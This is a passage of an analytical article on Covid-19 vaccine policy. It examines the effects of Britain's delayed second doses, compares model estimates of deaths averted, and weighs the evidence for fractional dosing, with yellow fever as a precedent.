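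Officials may also expect more blame for harm they cause by acting than for harm they allow by waiting. If a patient dies of Covid-19 nine weeks after a first dose, the patient and the cancelled appointment can be identified, but nobody can identify the people who would have lived if they had been vaccinated sooner. A NACI witness told Canadian MPs, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, "If I were able to just stick to label, I would," and added that life would be much easier. The FDA's statement, which listed several harms from changing the schedule and none from keeping it, fits this explanation. But British and Canadian officials faced the same risk of blame and went ahead. It may have helped that several bodies shared the British decision, whereas the FDA would have been changing its own authorisation. The American documents do not establish whether fear of blame influenced the agency,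 and its officials may simply have believed that the tested schedule would save more lives.

The clearest documented difference between the countries was whose evidence could justify a change. In Britain and Canada, public bodies did their own calculations from the company trials, and Canadian officials added data from Quebec and British Columbia. The FDA left this work to the manufacturers. Pfizer had little reason to do it quickly, because it could already sell every dose it made and a poor result would have damaged a successful product. American health records could not fill the gap because, as NACI pointed out, US data on a single dose stopped when people had their second, after three or four weeks. As long as American clinics followed that schedule, the FDA would have to look abroad for evidence on how a single dose performed at week eight.

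## What happened after the schedules changed

By the spring of 2021, millions of people in Britain had gone more than five weeks with one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, so researchers could measure protection in the weeks that Pfizer's trial had not covered. Without a randomised trial, they had to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people who may have differed in health, behaviour or exposure to the virus.

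### One dose in ordinary use

Researchers at England's public health agency started from the community testing programme. They took people who had symptoms and a laboratory test, and looked up their vaccination records. If a vaccine works, vaccinated people are rarer among those who test positive than among those who test negative:

effectiveness = 100 × (1 − odds of vaccination among positives ÷ odds of vaccination among negatives)

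The odds are the number of vaccinated people divided by the number of unvaccinated people. People who accept vaccines may also be more willing to get tested, so including only people who had sought a test removes one source of error.

An early study covered 156,930 people aged 70 and over. According to SPS's *Effectiveness of the Pfizer-BioNTech and Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccines on covid-19 related symptoms*, a summary for NHS staff, one dose of Pfizer's vaccine was 61% effective against illness after four weeks, and its effectiveness then levelled off. One dose of AstraZeneca's was 60% effective after four weeks and 73% effective from day 35.

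*Serological responses and vaccine effectiveness for extended COVID-19 vaccine schedules in England* (Amirthalingam, Lopez Bernal and colleagues, 2021) used tests up to 18 June 2021 and included 384,297 people in its analysis of Pfizer's vaccine. Four weeks after one dose, the vaccine was 52% effective in people aged 80 and over (interval 39% to 63%), 53% in those aged 65 to 79 (45% to 60%) and 58% in those aged 50 to 64. Protection stayed at about the same level until week 8 in the oldest group and week 10 in those aged 65 to 79. The estimates showed some sign of a 10–20% fall by week 10, but the intervals were wide.

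The steep fall that Robertson's group had feared did not happen. But protection was far below the 89% that the JCVI's modellers had assumed, probably because these people were older than most trial volunteers and were exposed to the Alpha variant. By the annex's rule for people at equal risk, one dose each was still slightly better, since twice 52% is 104%, compared with the 95% expected from two doses.

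AstraZeneca's vaccine, for which the JCVI had direct trial evidence up to week 12, seemed to fade more. Its effectiveness fell from 55% after four weeks to 40% from day 70 in people aged 65 to 79, and from 50% to 26% in people aged 50 to 64. Delta may explain some of the fall in the younger group. The study included people aged 50 to 64 only if they had their first dose after 1 February, so none reached day 70 before mid-April, and Delta replaced Alpha from May.

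The method also produced errors. Among people aged 65 to 79, the odds of testing positive seven to nine days after a first Pfizer dose were 19% higher for the vaccinated than for the unvaccinated. The vaccine can't have caused infections, so the vaccinated group was probably more exposed to the virus. If that difference had persisted, the true effectiveness in week 4 would have been about 60% rather than the estimated 53%.

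The results for severe illness, which the trials had barely measured, were better. Amirthalingam and colleagues estimated that one dose gave 75–85% protection against hospital admission or death. *Interim findings from first-dose mass COVID-19 vaccination roll-out and COVID-19 hospital admissions* used linked vaccination, GP, test and hospital records for 5.4 million people in Scotland, about 99% of the population. It estimated that a first Pfizer dose was 91% effective against hospital admission (interval 85% to 94%). Its data ended on 22 February, so it provided little evidence about people who had waited longer than about eight weeks.

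Results from English care homes were more worrying. *Effectiveness of BNT162b2 and ChAdOx-1 vaccines in residents of long-term care facilities* compares the rate of cases in vaccinated and unvaccinated residents. After one dose of either vaccine, the rate was 54% lower in weeks 6 and 7, 36% lower in weeks 8 to 10, and 17% lower from week 11, when the uncertainty range included no protection. In the first four weeks after a second dose, it was 60% lower. The separate estimates for each vaccine vary too erratically to show which one's protection faded.

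Residents eight weeks or more past a single dose had 1,069 cases. If they had been as well protected as people with a recent second dose, they would have had roughly 440 fewer. The number is small for a group of about 130,000 because the winter wave had passed by then. From week 11 there were 23 cases per 100,000 days of observation, compared with 385 among unvaccinated residents, whose figures probably date mostly from the winter.

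Monitoring also revealed a rare harm. According to Lim, the MHRA told the JCVI on 18 March about a cluster of unusual clots in the veins of the brain, combined with low platelet counts, after first doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine. The British cases were concentrated among younger people. The JCVI advised continuing to vaccinate the priority groups but held back its advice on healthy adults under 50. On 1 April it decided that, until it had more data, the next stage should go ahead only for people in their forties. Lim thought Britain could do this because it had strong surveillance and close control over who was vaccinated when, and might otherwise have had to pause the whole programme.

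First-doses-first had given more people a first injection before anyone knew of the clots. The models that compared dose intervals had counted only harm from Covid-19, not from the clots. Vaccinating older people first limited that harm.

### Late second doses

The JCVI had also relied on a late second dose working at least as well as a prompt one. Amirthalingam and colleagues tested this in CONSENSUS, a study that collected blood samples over 20 weeks from 750 people aged 50 to 89, recruited through GP networks in London. Two to five weeks after the second Pfizer dose, people who had waited 65 to 84 days for it had an average antibody level of 6,703 units, compared with 694 for those who had waited 19 to 29 days. With AstraZeneca's vaccine, the level was 1,093 after a gap of 65 to 84 days and 583 after 45 to 64 days.

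CONSENSUS did not randomly assign participants to a gap, and its laboratory measured antibodies that bind to the spike protein, not all of which block the virus. A randomised trial called Com-COV measured neutralising antibodies, which do block it, after gaps of 4 and 12 weeks. *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting* (Keeling, Moore and colleagues, 2023) reports that the longer gap gave levels 1.44 times as high for Pfizer's vaccine and 2.35 times as high for AstraZeneca's. Both studies found higher antibody levels after the longer gap, but for Pfizer's vaccine the difference was tenfold in CONSENSUS and less than twofold in Com-COV. Com-COV is the safer guide to the size of the effect because it was randomised and its measurement was more relevant.

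In people over 80, the longer gap between Pfizer doses raised peak antibody levels but left the response of immune cells that help clear infections 3.6 times weaker, according to another study by some of the same researchers. The longer gap may therefore have improved one part of their immune response at the expense of another. Even so, two Pfizer doses were more effective against illness in every age group, including the over-80s, when given more than 45 days apart than when given 19 to 29 days apart.

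### Why Britain went back to eight weeks

Delta made the second dose more valuable. Keeling and colleagues later took estimates of protection against illness from the English agency's studies. One dose of Pfizer's vaccine was estimated to give 63% protection against Alpha and 55% against Delta, while one dose of AstraZeneca's gave 63% against Alpha and 45% against Delta. Two Pfizer doses 12 weeks apart gave 88% against Alpha and 90% against Delta, so the second dose added 25 percentage points of protection against Alpha and 35 against Delta.

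A single dose was an estimated 80% effective against hospital admission with either Alpha or Delta. Two Pfizer doses were 93% effective against admission with Alpha and 97% with Delta. By these estimates, someone with one dose was about three times as likely to be admitted with Alpha as someone with two Pfizer doses, and nearly seven times as likely with Delta.

By the annex's arithmetic, second doses would probably have deserved priority by May even without Delta, which made the change more urgent. If one dose is 80% effective against death and two are 98% effective, the second adds 18 percentage points. An older person's second dose should therefore come before a younger person's first once the older person's risk of death is 4.4 times as high (80 ÷ 18). Everyone over 50 had already been offered a first dose, so the people next in line were healthy younger adults, and someone in their sixties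 was far more than 4.4 times as likely to die as someone in their thirties.

Ministers could make the change quickly because the MHRA's terms for both vaccines already allowed an eight-week gap. They later applied the shorter gap to everyone over 40 and then to all age groups as supply grew, according to Imai, Rawson and colleagues in *Quantifying the impact of delaying the second COVID-19 vaccine dose in England*.

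### Two estimates of the lives saved

Two groups, one at the University of Warwick and one at Imperial College London, each built a counterfactual model to simulate what would have happened in England if the gap between doses had stayed at three weeks.

Keeling and colleagues, the Warwick group, modelled England's population in 21 age bands and seven regions. They fitted the model to records of hospital admissions, hospital and intensive care occupancy, deaths, positive tests and the share of each variant. They then simulated the campaign from 8 December 2020 to 1 September 2021 with the same number of doses each day and the same order of first doses, but gave everyone a second dose after three weeks. Any doses left each day went to unvaccinated people.

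They did this twice, first assuming that two doses three weeks apart worked as well as two doses 12 weeks apart, then assuming that the shorter gap protected less well against infection and illness. To estimate how much less, they used Com-COV's antibody ratios and a published curve relating antibody levels to protection. This lowered two-dose efficacy against Alpha illness from 88% to 82% for Pfizer's vaccine and from 80% to 66% for AstraZeneca's. They left protection against severe disease unchanged for lack of evidence.

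The Imperial group, Imai and colleagues, used a different transmission model, fitted to English data that included blood surveys and population-wide testing. In their main analysis, they assumed that both gaps gave the same protection and that protection from a single dose did not wane. In their 2022 preprint, they estimated that the delay averted 9,400 deaths. The published version, *Quantifying the effect of delaying the second COVID-19 vaccine dose in England* (2023), raised the estimate to 10,100, the difference between 64,800 deaths with a three-week gap (interval 60,200 to 68,900) and 54,700 with the actual schedule (52,800 to 55,600).

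| Estimate | Deaths averted | Hospital admissions averted |
|---|---|---|
| Warwick, short gap equally effective | 4,600 (3,700–5,500) | 38,400 (31,900–46,600) |
| Warwick, short gap less effective | 7,400 (5,600–9,400) | 56,600 (45,800–71,500) |
| Imperial, preprint | 9,400 | 64,000 |
| Imperial, published version | 10,100 | 58,000 |

The Warwick estimates of deaths averted don't agree with the total deaths in the same paper. Keeling and colleagues list 61,200 deaths under the real schedule, 69,300 with a three-week gap that worked equally well, and 74,900 with one that worked less well. The differences are 8,100 and 13,700, nearly twice the reported numbers of deaths averted. The average of a set of differences equals the difference between the averages, so the two sets of figures can't both describe the same simulations over the same period. The modellers' summary, *Re-examining SARS-CoV-2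 vaccine targeting and dose separation in England*, repeats both sets without explaining the discrepancy.

The groups also started from different baselines. Imperial's simulation of the real schedule gave 54,700 deaths and Warwick's gave 61,200, over almost the same months. The groups may have counted deaths differently, but the gap of 6,500 is more than half of Imperial's estimated benefit. The estimates therefore support a benefit of several thousand deaths averted, perhaps more than 10,000, but are too imprecise to narrow that range.

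In the Warwick model, the order of vaccination made more difference than the gap between doses. Vaccinating the youngest adults first, with the 12-week gap unchanged, led to 84,500 simulated deaths.

### Losses in spring and gains in summer

The Imperial group found that the delay led to more hospital admissions and deaths among older people in the spring of 2021 but fewer in the summer. In the spring, many older people had received only one dose when the original three-week schedule would have given them two. But by the start of April, the delay had given at least some protection to 7.7 million more people, many of them younger adults who would otherwise have spread the virus. This indirectly protected older people when Delta caused a new wave.

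The JCVI had defended the delay mainly as a way to prevent deaths among the most vulnerable during the winter wave. In the Imperial simulation, total admissions were lower with the delay throughout, but the difference became much clearer from late May. Imai and colleagues acknowledged that the benefit would have been smaller if Delta had emerged three months later. Nobody knew in December 2020 that Delta was coming, so part of the estimated benefit came from luck rather than the committee's reasoning.

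They also attributed part of the summer gain to timing, because people who had their second dose early lost protection earlier. They estimated that by the beginning of July, 10 million people would have been 24 weeks or more past their second dose under a three-week gap, compared with 7 million under the real schedule. These figures can't be literally true, because 24 weeks before July was mid-January, when the campaign was only five weeks old. They probably count people whom the model had moved to a group with reduced protection, which happened after 24 weeks on average but could happen much sooner for some. If so, the simulation made some people's protection fade too early, which would exaggerate the advantage of a late second dose. The delay was still better when they tried slower waning.

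Neither group tested a compromise, such as prompt second doses for the over-80s and a delay for everyone else, or a gap of six or eight weeks from the start. Imai and colleagues cited another modelling study in which the best plan was to vaccinate the oldest fully and delay second doses only for people under 75. They argued that England had effectively done this, because about a quarter of people over 80 had received a first dose before the JCVI changed its advice. But that left about three-quarters of them with a 12-week gap. The two models are evidence that 12 weeks was better than three for the country as a whole, but not that it was better than a plan that gave the oldest people prompt second doses.

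### What the modellers held constant

Both groups assumed that the gap between doses would not have changed how people behaved or when ministers lifted lockdown rules. England lifted its restrictions in steps between 8 March and 19 July 2021. In the Imperial simulation of a three-week gap, admissions peaked at 2,030 a day on 22 July, according to O'Hare's news story for the college, *Delaying second doses of vaccine reduced COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths*. Ministers who saw that peak coming would probably have postponed the last step, and many people would have become more careful on their own. Some of the simulated deaths would then not have happened, but the lockdown would have lasted longer. Both groups acknowledged this problem.

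Imai and colleagues also tested other assumptions, including weaker and stronger vaccines. The delay was better in every case, and the admissions averted ranged from 39,000 to 211,000 in the preprint. This makes the direction of the effect more credible than its size, although every case used the same assumption about behaviour.

Matt Keeling of the Warwick group had also contributed to the advice the group was assessing, while serving on the JCVI, according to Freiberger (2023), in *Learning from COVID*. The paper's conclusion that the advice was "extremely well judged" therefore deserves less weight than its numbers, which other researchers can check. The Imperial group reached a similar conclusion, which is some reassurance, but the two groups used much of the same English data and many of the same estimates of vaccine effectiveness, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement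 between independent studies.

### Whether early data prompted the delay

England changed its schedule too soon for real-world data on effectiveness to have informed the decision. The Imperial group nonetheless wrote that early data of this kind informed England's strategy, and O'Hare's story describes the change as following such evidence. The JCVI agreed on the 12-week limit on 22 December 2020, two weeks after England began vaccinating, and a first dose takes about that long to start working. Lim's account of the meeting mentions no real-world results. The two papers that the preprint cites for the evidence behind the decision were published in 2021 and 2022.

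Real-world data justified keeping the policy once it was in place. The Imperial group's description fits Canada's March 2021 decision much better, because NACI had real-world data to draw on.

On 16 April 2026, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on vaccines and treatments in Hallett's *Module 4 Report* (2026). In a statement that day, Hallett called the development, manufacture and distribution of vaccines one of the pandemic's success stories. She was praising the whole programme, including early purchasing and fast trials, so her statement is weak evidence of how much the longer gap between doses contributed.

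### Other countries and other variants

Canada's four-month gap has been studied less than Britain's. Imai and colleagues cited a study that found strong antibody responses in people who had Pfizer doses 16 weeks apart. But they wrote in 2022 that no retrospective estimates of the effect of different strategies were yet available for other countries, so Canada had only forecasts at that point.

Some simulations for other settings found smaller gains. *The impact of prioritisation and dosing intervals* reports a European model in which clinics gave AstraZeneca's vaccine to 0.1% of the population a day. In that model, a 12-week gap led to 4% fewer deaths and 3% fewer hospital admissions than a three-week gap, but 2% more infections. On the Imperial figures, England's delay cut deaths by about 16%. *Deviation from the recommended schedule* found that delay could reduce admissions and deaths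 while people were waiting for their second dose, but bring no overall benefit over a longer period if one dose did little to prevent infection.

A study in Brazil showed how a different variant could weaken the case for delaying second doses. *Effectiveness of ChAdOx1 vaccine in older adults during SARS-CoV-2 Gamma variant circulation* covers people aged 60 and over in São Paulo state who received AstraZeneca's vaccine with a three-month gap between doses while the Gamma variant was spreading. Four weeks or more after one dose, the vaccine was 33.4% effective against illness, 55.1% against hospital admission and 61.8% against death. After two doses, the figures were 77.9%, 87.6% and 93.6%. For people at equal risk, giving everyone one dose would still have prevented more deaths than giving half of them two, since twice 61.8% is more than 93.6%. But giving half of them two doses would have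 prevented more cases of illness, since twice 33.4% is 66.8%, which is less than 77.9%.

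## The case for smaller Covid-19 doses

Delaying second doses left millions of people relying on one injection for weeks. Fractional dosing would have let everyone get both injections on the tested schedule, with less vaccine in each. But nobody had measured how well two smaller doses prevented Covid-19. The case for them was based on blood samples from early trials and, from the spring of 2021, on a curve relating antibody levels to protection.

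### Half doses of Moderna's vaccine

On 3 January 2021 an interviewer asked Moncef Slaoui of the American vaccine programme why the country was not spacing out its doses as Britain was. According to CBS News' *Transcript* (2021), Slaoui replied that the second dose raised the immune response tenfold, and that leaving people without it for months without data "would not be responsible". The alternative he described was to give people aged 18 to 55 two half doses of Moderna's vaccine, which he said produced an "identical immune response" and would cover twice as many people.

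He was relying on a trial that Moderna had run in 2020 with 600 healthy adults at eight American sites. Researchers randomly assigned them in equal numbers to two injections, 28 days apart, of 50 micrograms, 100 micrograms (the standard dose) or a placebo. Two weeks after the second injection, the average neutralising antibody level among people under 55 was 1,733 with the half dose and 1,909 with the full dose. Among older participants, the average was slightly higher with the half dose, at 1,827 against 1,686.

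These averages probably made the two doses look more alike than they were. The laboratory test could not measure levels above about 2,032, so researchers recorded anything higher as 2,032. The averages were close to that ceiling, which suggests that many people in both groups had reached it. In a separate test, antibodies that bind to the spike protein were about a fifth lower in younger people after two half doses than after two full doses. "Similar" would have been fairer than "identical", though a gap of a fifth is small for half the vaccine.

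The FDA rejected the idea the next day. Paul Offit, a member of its vaccine advisory panel, praised the decision in FDAnews' *FDA Correct to Turn Down Proposed Half-Dosing of Moderna Vaccine, Experts Say*. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, supported half doses for younger people if the data justified them, as reported in FDAnews' *U.S. Not Likely to Allow Half-Doses of Moderna’s Vaccine for Younger Patients*. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health were still examining the data on 6 January, according to Buntz (2021), *Moderna and NIH assessing whether COVID-19 vaccine doses can be halved*.

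### From antibody levels to efficacy

In January nobody knew how much a drop of a fifth or a half in antibody levels would reduce protection. That spring, researchers in Australia offered an answer in *Neutralizing antibody levels are highly predictive of immune protection* (Khoury, Cromer and colleagues, 2021), which compared seven vaccines that had been through both early trials measuring antibodies and large trials counting illnesses.

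Laboratories use different tests, so their raw numbers are not comparable. The researchers therefore divided each vaccine's average antibody level by the average in people who had recovered from Covid-19, as measured in the same study. They plotted this ratio against the vaccine's efficacy, added a point for recovered people, and fitted a curve. For a person with antibody level n, the curve has the form

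protection = 1 ÷ (1 + (n50 ÷ n)^k)

where n50 is the level that gives 50% protection and k sets how steeply protection rises. A vaccine's efficacy is the average of this protection over everyone who receives it, since people's antibody levels vary widely. The best estimate of n50 was 20.2% of the average level in recovered people (interval 14.4% to 28.4%). For severe disease it was only 3% (0.7% to 13%).

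While the researchers were finishing their preprint, *What level of neutralising antibody protects from COVID-19?*, the makers of another vaccine, Covaxin, announced an efficacy of 80.6%. The curve closely matched this new result, giving an estimate of 79.4% from the vaccine's antibody level alone.

The case for fractional dosing depends on the curve flattening at high antibody levels. Moderna's full dose produced about four times the average antibody level in recovered people, or 20 times n50. Halving that leaves ten times n50, so protection falls only a little. AstraZeneca's vaccine produced about half the recovered level, less than three times n50, so halving it would reduce protection much more.

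However, Khoury and colleagues compared different vaccines at full dose, whereas fractional dosing involves different amounts of one vaccine. The inference works only if a small dose of Moderna's vaccine protects as well as any other vaccine that produces the same antibody level. That may not hold if antibodies accompany protection without causing all of it, or if a smaller dose affects immune cells differently.

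Later evidence supported the curve over the range that mattered most. In *Correlates of Protection, Thresholds of Protection, and Immunobridging*, Khoury, Schlub and colleagues (2023) compared the curve with three studies of vaccinated people who did or did not catch Covid-19, and found close agreement wherever those studies had enough data. They calculated that a vaccine producing 44% of Moderna's antibody level would very probably be more than 80% effective against the original virus.

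### A worked example

In *Fractionation of vaccine doses could extend limited supplies and reduce mortality* (July 2021), Cowling, Lim and Cobey applied the curve to Moderna's first trial, which included a quarter dose. (This is Wey Wen Lim of the University of Hong Kong, not the JCVI's Wei Shen Lim.)

1. Two weeks after the second injection, people given 25 micrograms had an average neutralising level of 340, against 654 for those given 100 micrograms. The quarter dose therefore produced 52% of the antibodies.
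2. On the curve, halving the antibodies from a 95% effective vaccine leaves an efficacy of 85–90%.
3. The same stock covers four times as many people.

Suppose a country has 4 million people at equal risk and enough vaccine to give 1 million of them two full doses. Without vaccination, 1% of them, or 40,000 people, would fall ill over the next few months. Giving 1 million people full doses would leave 30,500 cases, with 500 among the vaccinated and 30,000 among everyone else. Giving all 4 million people quarter doses, at 85% efficacy, would leave 6,000 cases.

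In general, a fraction f of the dose prevents more illness when

efficacy of the fractional dose > f × efficacy of the full dose

so a quarter dose of a 95% effective vaccine needs to be only about 24% effective. This is the JCVI modellers' rule for single doses, applied to dose size.

The antibody figures in the first step came from groups of only 13 and 14 people. A second laboratory test in the same trial gave levels of 112 and 344, so the quarter dose produced about a third as many antibodies as the full dose, instead of half. That would lower the predicted efficacy to the low 80s. Even a large error in the antibody ratio hardly changes the comparison, because the alternative is no vaccine.

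### Deaths in a simulated epidemic

Więcek, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Testing fractional doses of COVID-19 vaccines*, extended the comparison to a spreading epidemic. The group included the economists Michael Kremer and Alex Tabarrok, who had earlier campaigned for first-doses-first. They simulated one wave in which clinics vaccinated the oldest people first. With full doses, clinics vaccinated 0.25% of the population a day, roughly the global median rate. Half doses doubled that rate and quarter doses quadrupled it. The table shows the change in deaths compared with full doses. Each range covers epidemics from nearly stable to fast-growing.

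| Efficacy of full dose | Antibodies from smaller dose, as a share of full dose | Efficacy of smaller dose | Deaths averted by half doses | Deaths averted by quarter doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 95% | 22 to 47% | 37 to 80% |
| 95% | 40% | 87% | 18 to 34% | 34 to 73% |
| 95% | 20% | 76% | 13 to 22% | 29 to 60% |
| 70% | 40% | 49% | −1 to 15% | 24 to 40% |
| 70% | 20% | 34% | −26 to −5% | −3 to 21% |

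In the table, half doses of a highly effective vaccine saved lives even if they produced only 20% of the antibodies that full doses did. Half doses of a 70% effective vaccine were no longer clearly worthwhile at 40%, and at 20% they increased deaths. Fractional dosing was therefore much less risky for Moderna's vaccine than for AstraZeneca's, or for any vaccine that a variant had already weakened. The table may overestimate deaths, because vaccines usually protect better against severe disease than against infection.

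The lower part of the curve is also less certain. The preprint by Khoury and colleagues estimated that a fivefold fall in antibodies would reduce a 95% effective vaccine's efficacy to 67%. Więcek and colleagues, using the published version, estimated 76%. Both figures are well above the 47.5% that a half dose needs to break even.

The case for smaller doses of Pfizer's vaccine was less clear. In an early non-randomized trial, a third of the standard dose produced an average antibody level of 166 three weeks after the second injection, against 161 for the full dose, and Cowling and colleagues considered the responses comparable. Więcek and colleagues predicted 70–85% efficacy for doses of one third and two thirds. Both groups thought smaller doses looked useful, but they disagreed on how much protection people would lose.

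### AstraZeneca's accidental half dose

By 2021, only AstraZeneca's researchers had measured the efficacy of a reduced dose in a large trial. A measurement discrepancy had left some British volunteers with a first injection of 22 billion virus particles instead of 50 billion. Based on that group's 90.0% efficacy, Buntz wrote in January that the company had "inadvertently discovered" that halving the first dose could boost efficacy. Cowling and colleagues made a careful case for more research, but still found the lower limit of the confidence interval, 67%, "very reassuring".

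The gap between doses was a more ordinary possible explanation, because many in the low-dose group had waited unusually long for the second injection. By March there were enough cases to compare shorter and longer waits among people who had received two full doses. Voysey, Clemens and colleagues (2021), in *Single-dose administration and the influence of the timing of the booster dose*, reported efficacy of 81.3% (confidence interval 60.3% to 91.2%) for people who had waited at least 12 weeks, and 55.1% (33.0% to 69.9%) for those who had waited less than six. Binding antibody levels in adults aged 18 to 55 were 2.3 times as high after the longer wait.

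A long gap between doses could therefore account for most of the apparent advantage of the small first dose, and the group's younger age and chance might explain the rest. The evidence on gaps was also exploratory, because nobody had randomly assigned people to wait. But it fitted the general pattern that a later booster works better, whereas few researchers would have predicted that less vaccine protects better.

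The trial suggests that a smaller first dose did no obvious harm to adults under 56 who had a full second dose about three months later. But that regimen saves only 28% of the vaccine, and nobody in the group had two small doses. We can infer little from this result about Slaoui's plan or quarter doses of an mRNA vaccine.

### Older people, waning and syringes

The evidence for smaller doses was weakest for the people most likely to die. Only 22 of Moderna's 600 volunteers were 75 or over, and Slaoui had limited the proposal to people under 56. Even if small doses worked equally well at every age, it might have been wrong to give them to the oldest, for the same reason that an older person's second dose could prevent more deaths than a younger person's first. If half doses cut efficacy from 95% to 87%, giving an 80-year-old a full course prevents more deaths than splitting it with a younger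 adult when the older person's risk of dying is more than about 11 times as high (87 ÷ 8). The gap in risk between England's over-80s and the average younger person was that large. A sensible plan would have kept full doses for the very old and given smaller ones to younger adults, who also tend to have stronger immune responses.

Smaller doses might also wear off sooner. Więcek and colleagues left waning out of their simulation, but a rough estimate is possible using the Australian preprint's assumption that neutralising antibodies halve about every 90 days. If they decline at the same rate whatever the dose, someone who starts with half the antibodies of a full-dose recipient would lose protection, and need a booster, about three months earlier. Więcek and colleagues thought this acceptable because later deliveries could supply the boosters. Protection against severe disease should last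 longer, as it needs far fewer antibodies. If antibodies declined faster after smaller doses, boosters would be needed more than three months earlier.

Critics could also call small doses second-class treatment. Więcek and colleagues answered that a half dose of Moderna's vaccine might protect better than a full dose of AstraZeneca's, and that people at the back of the queue gained most from a faster programme. If a year-long programme goes twice as fast, someone who would have waited two weeks is vaccinated one week sooner, and the last person six months sooner.

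Smaller doses also posed practical problems, because staff had to draw smaller volumes accurately and puncture each vial more often. An error of 0.05 millilitres is a tenth of Moderna's standard 0.5 millilitre injection but a fifth of a half dose. For a vaccine on the flat part of the dose-response curve, an occasional error of that size would reduce protection only slightly.

Delivery was a more serious limit, because quarter doses stretch the supply fourfold only if clinics can give four times as many injections. American clinics had used only about a third of their doses when Slaoui spoke, so halving the dose would not have sped up vaccination that week. But low-income countries, with about a tenth of the world's people, had received only 0.2% of the vaccine delivered worldwide by mid-2021. Cowling and colleagues acknowledged that shortages of staff and syringes also slowed vaccination,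 but judged the shortage of vaccine the greatest constraint.

### Why no programme adopted them

When Więcek and colleagues published their analysis in February 2022, no regulator or immunisation committee had recommended fractional doses for Covid-19, although countries had used them against yellow fever. WHO's vaccine advisers had encouraged more research in August 2021. In Marginal Revolution's *Alternative Dosing* (2021), Tabarrok blamed "a huge status quo bias" and thought starting in January could have vaccinated tens or perhaps hundreds of millions more people. Sarah Cobey said officials should not wait for lengthy data collection while people were dying.

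Tabarrok was probably too confident about January, when the curve did not yet exist and the best evidence covered one vaccine. By July the argument was much stronger, and a country short of Moderna's vaccine could reasonably have offered half doses to younger adults while monitoring the results. Więcek and colleagues suggested a similar rollout, limited to some regions or low-risk groups, with larger second doses or boosters if the small doses proved less effective than hoped.

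As with longer gaps between doses, manufacturers had little reason to produce the missing evidence on smaller doses. Więcek and colleagues estimated that an extra course of vaccine was worth $500 to $1,000 to society, while companies received $6 to $40 for it. If countries learned to get two doses out of one, a company could lose sales, and it would share the blame if anything went wrong. A government that ran a trial would pay its full cost, though the results would help every country. Between June and August 2021 the economists contacted officials and researchers in several countries and found much interest, but everyone wanted more data first.

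In November 2021 the FDA authorised a 50-microgram Moderna booster for all adults, the same amount it had rejected for first courses in January. Moderna's own trial of the booster, in 344 people who had already had two doses, persuaded it. The booster raised their antibodies to about the peak they had reached after full doses. Staff drew half the usual volume from ordinary vials, so the practical problems were manageable.

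Several small trials tested fractional first courses without sponsorship from the manufacturers. In Belgium, researchers gave 145 adults under 56 either 20 micrograms of Pfizer's vaccine or the full 30. *Safety and immunogenicity of a reduced dose* reports that the smaller dose produced 71% of the full dose's binding antibody level (interval 54% to 94%). The researchers had required the lower limit to be above 67%, so the smaller dose failed the test. A Dutch trial compared a fifth of Moderna's dose, injected into the skin, with the full dose in 150 people aged 18 to 30. *Immunogenicity and reactogenicity of intradermal mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 vaccination* reports that the smaller dose again produced about 70% of the antibodies and missed its target.

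Both trials tested whether a smaller dose protected the recipient nearly as well as a full dose. In a shortage, officials need to know whether a fifth of the dose gives more than a fifth of the protection. On the curve relating antibody levels to efficacy, 70% of the antibodies from a 95% effective vaccine would give an efficacy of a little over 90%. The Dutch trial supported fractional dosing in a shortage, even though the smaller dose failed the trial's test.

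A non-randomised study in Brazil examined protection after half doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine. Więcek and colleagues knew of several more antibody trials in preparation, but no planned trial that would count illnesses. In October 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, invited proposals to test fractional boosters and third doses, but not first courses.

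A Nigerian trial of half and quarter doses began enrolling in June 2022. *Safety and immunogenicity of fractional COVID-19 vaccine doses in Nigerian adults* reports similar responses at every dose. For AstraZeneca's vaccine, antibodies rose at least 2.5-fold in 31% of people after a full dose, 28% after a half dose and 34% after a quarter. But 68% of the participants analysed already had antibodies from infection or vaccination, so the result shows little about how well small doses would have protected people in early 2021, when most had not been exposed to either the virus or a vaccine.

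## Smaller doses in use against yellow fever and mpox

Health services have given a fifth of the usual vaccine dose on a large scale against two other diseases, yellow fever in 2016 and mpox in 2022. Officials had no trial in either case that counted illnesses after the smaller dose. They had antibody measurements from a few hundred people, about as much evidence as there was for half doses of Moderna's vaccine in January 2021, but they had a clearer idea of what the measurements meant for yellow fever and mpox.

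### The yellow fever shortage of 2016

Mosquitoes spread yellow fever, which kills 30–60% of people who become severely ill. An outbreak began in Angola in December 2015 and spread to the Democratic Republic of Congo, with 962 confirmed cases and more than 7,000 suspected ones across the two countries (Casey, Harris and colleagues, 2019, *Immunogenicity of Fractional-Dose Vaccine during a Yellow Fever Outbreak*). The usual response is to vaccinate everyone nearby, since one full dose normally protects for life.

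WHO and its partners keep 6 million doses of yellow fever vaccine a year for emergencies. By June 2016 they had used up this stockpile twice since February, according to WHO's *Lower doses of yellow fever vaccine could be used in emergencies* (2016). Congolese officials wanted to vaccinate 10.5 million people but had 5.8 million doses, according to ContagionLive's *Fractional Yellow Fever Vaccine Dose Remains Protective After a Decade*.

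Yellow fever vaccine is a weakened live virus that multiplies after the injection, which may make up for a smaller starting amount. Manufacturers also put in far more virus than the WHO minimum of 1,000 international units (a measure of live virus) per dose. In 2009 the Brazilian manufacturer Bio-Manguinhos tested a batch with 27,476 units per dose, so a fifth of a dose contained about 5,500.

The company gave 749 healthy young men from the army one of six doses, ranging from 27,476 units down to 31. At doses of 587 units or more, at least 97% of them developed antibodies, according to *Duration of post-vaccination immunity to yellow fever in volunteers*. At 158 units, 88.5% did, according to *Low-Dose Yellow Fever Vaccine in Adults in Africa* (Kimathi, Juan-Giner and colleagues, 2025). In a smaller Dutch trial, a fifth of the dose of a different manufacturer's vaccine, injected into the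 skin, worked as well as the full dose for a year.

WHO's *Fractional dose yellow fever vaccine as a dose-sparing option for outbreak response* (2016) rated confidence in this evidence as limited. Most of the volunteers were healthy men, none were young children, and follow-up lasted no more than a year. WHO could still recommend the smaller dose because scientists broadly agree on the level of neutralising antibodies associated with protection against yellow fever, so researchers only had to count how many people reached it. No such threshold existed for Covid-19 in January 2021.

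### WHO's conditions and the Kinshasa campaign

WHO's staff attached conditions to the smaller dose, including these:

- Countries should use it only in an emergency that exceeds the supply, and go back to full doses once the supply recovers.
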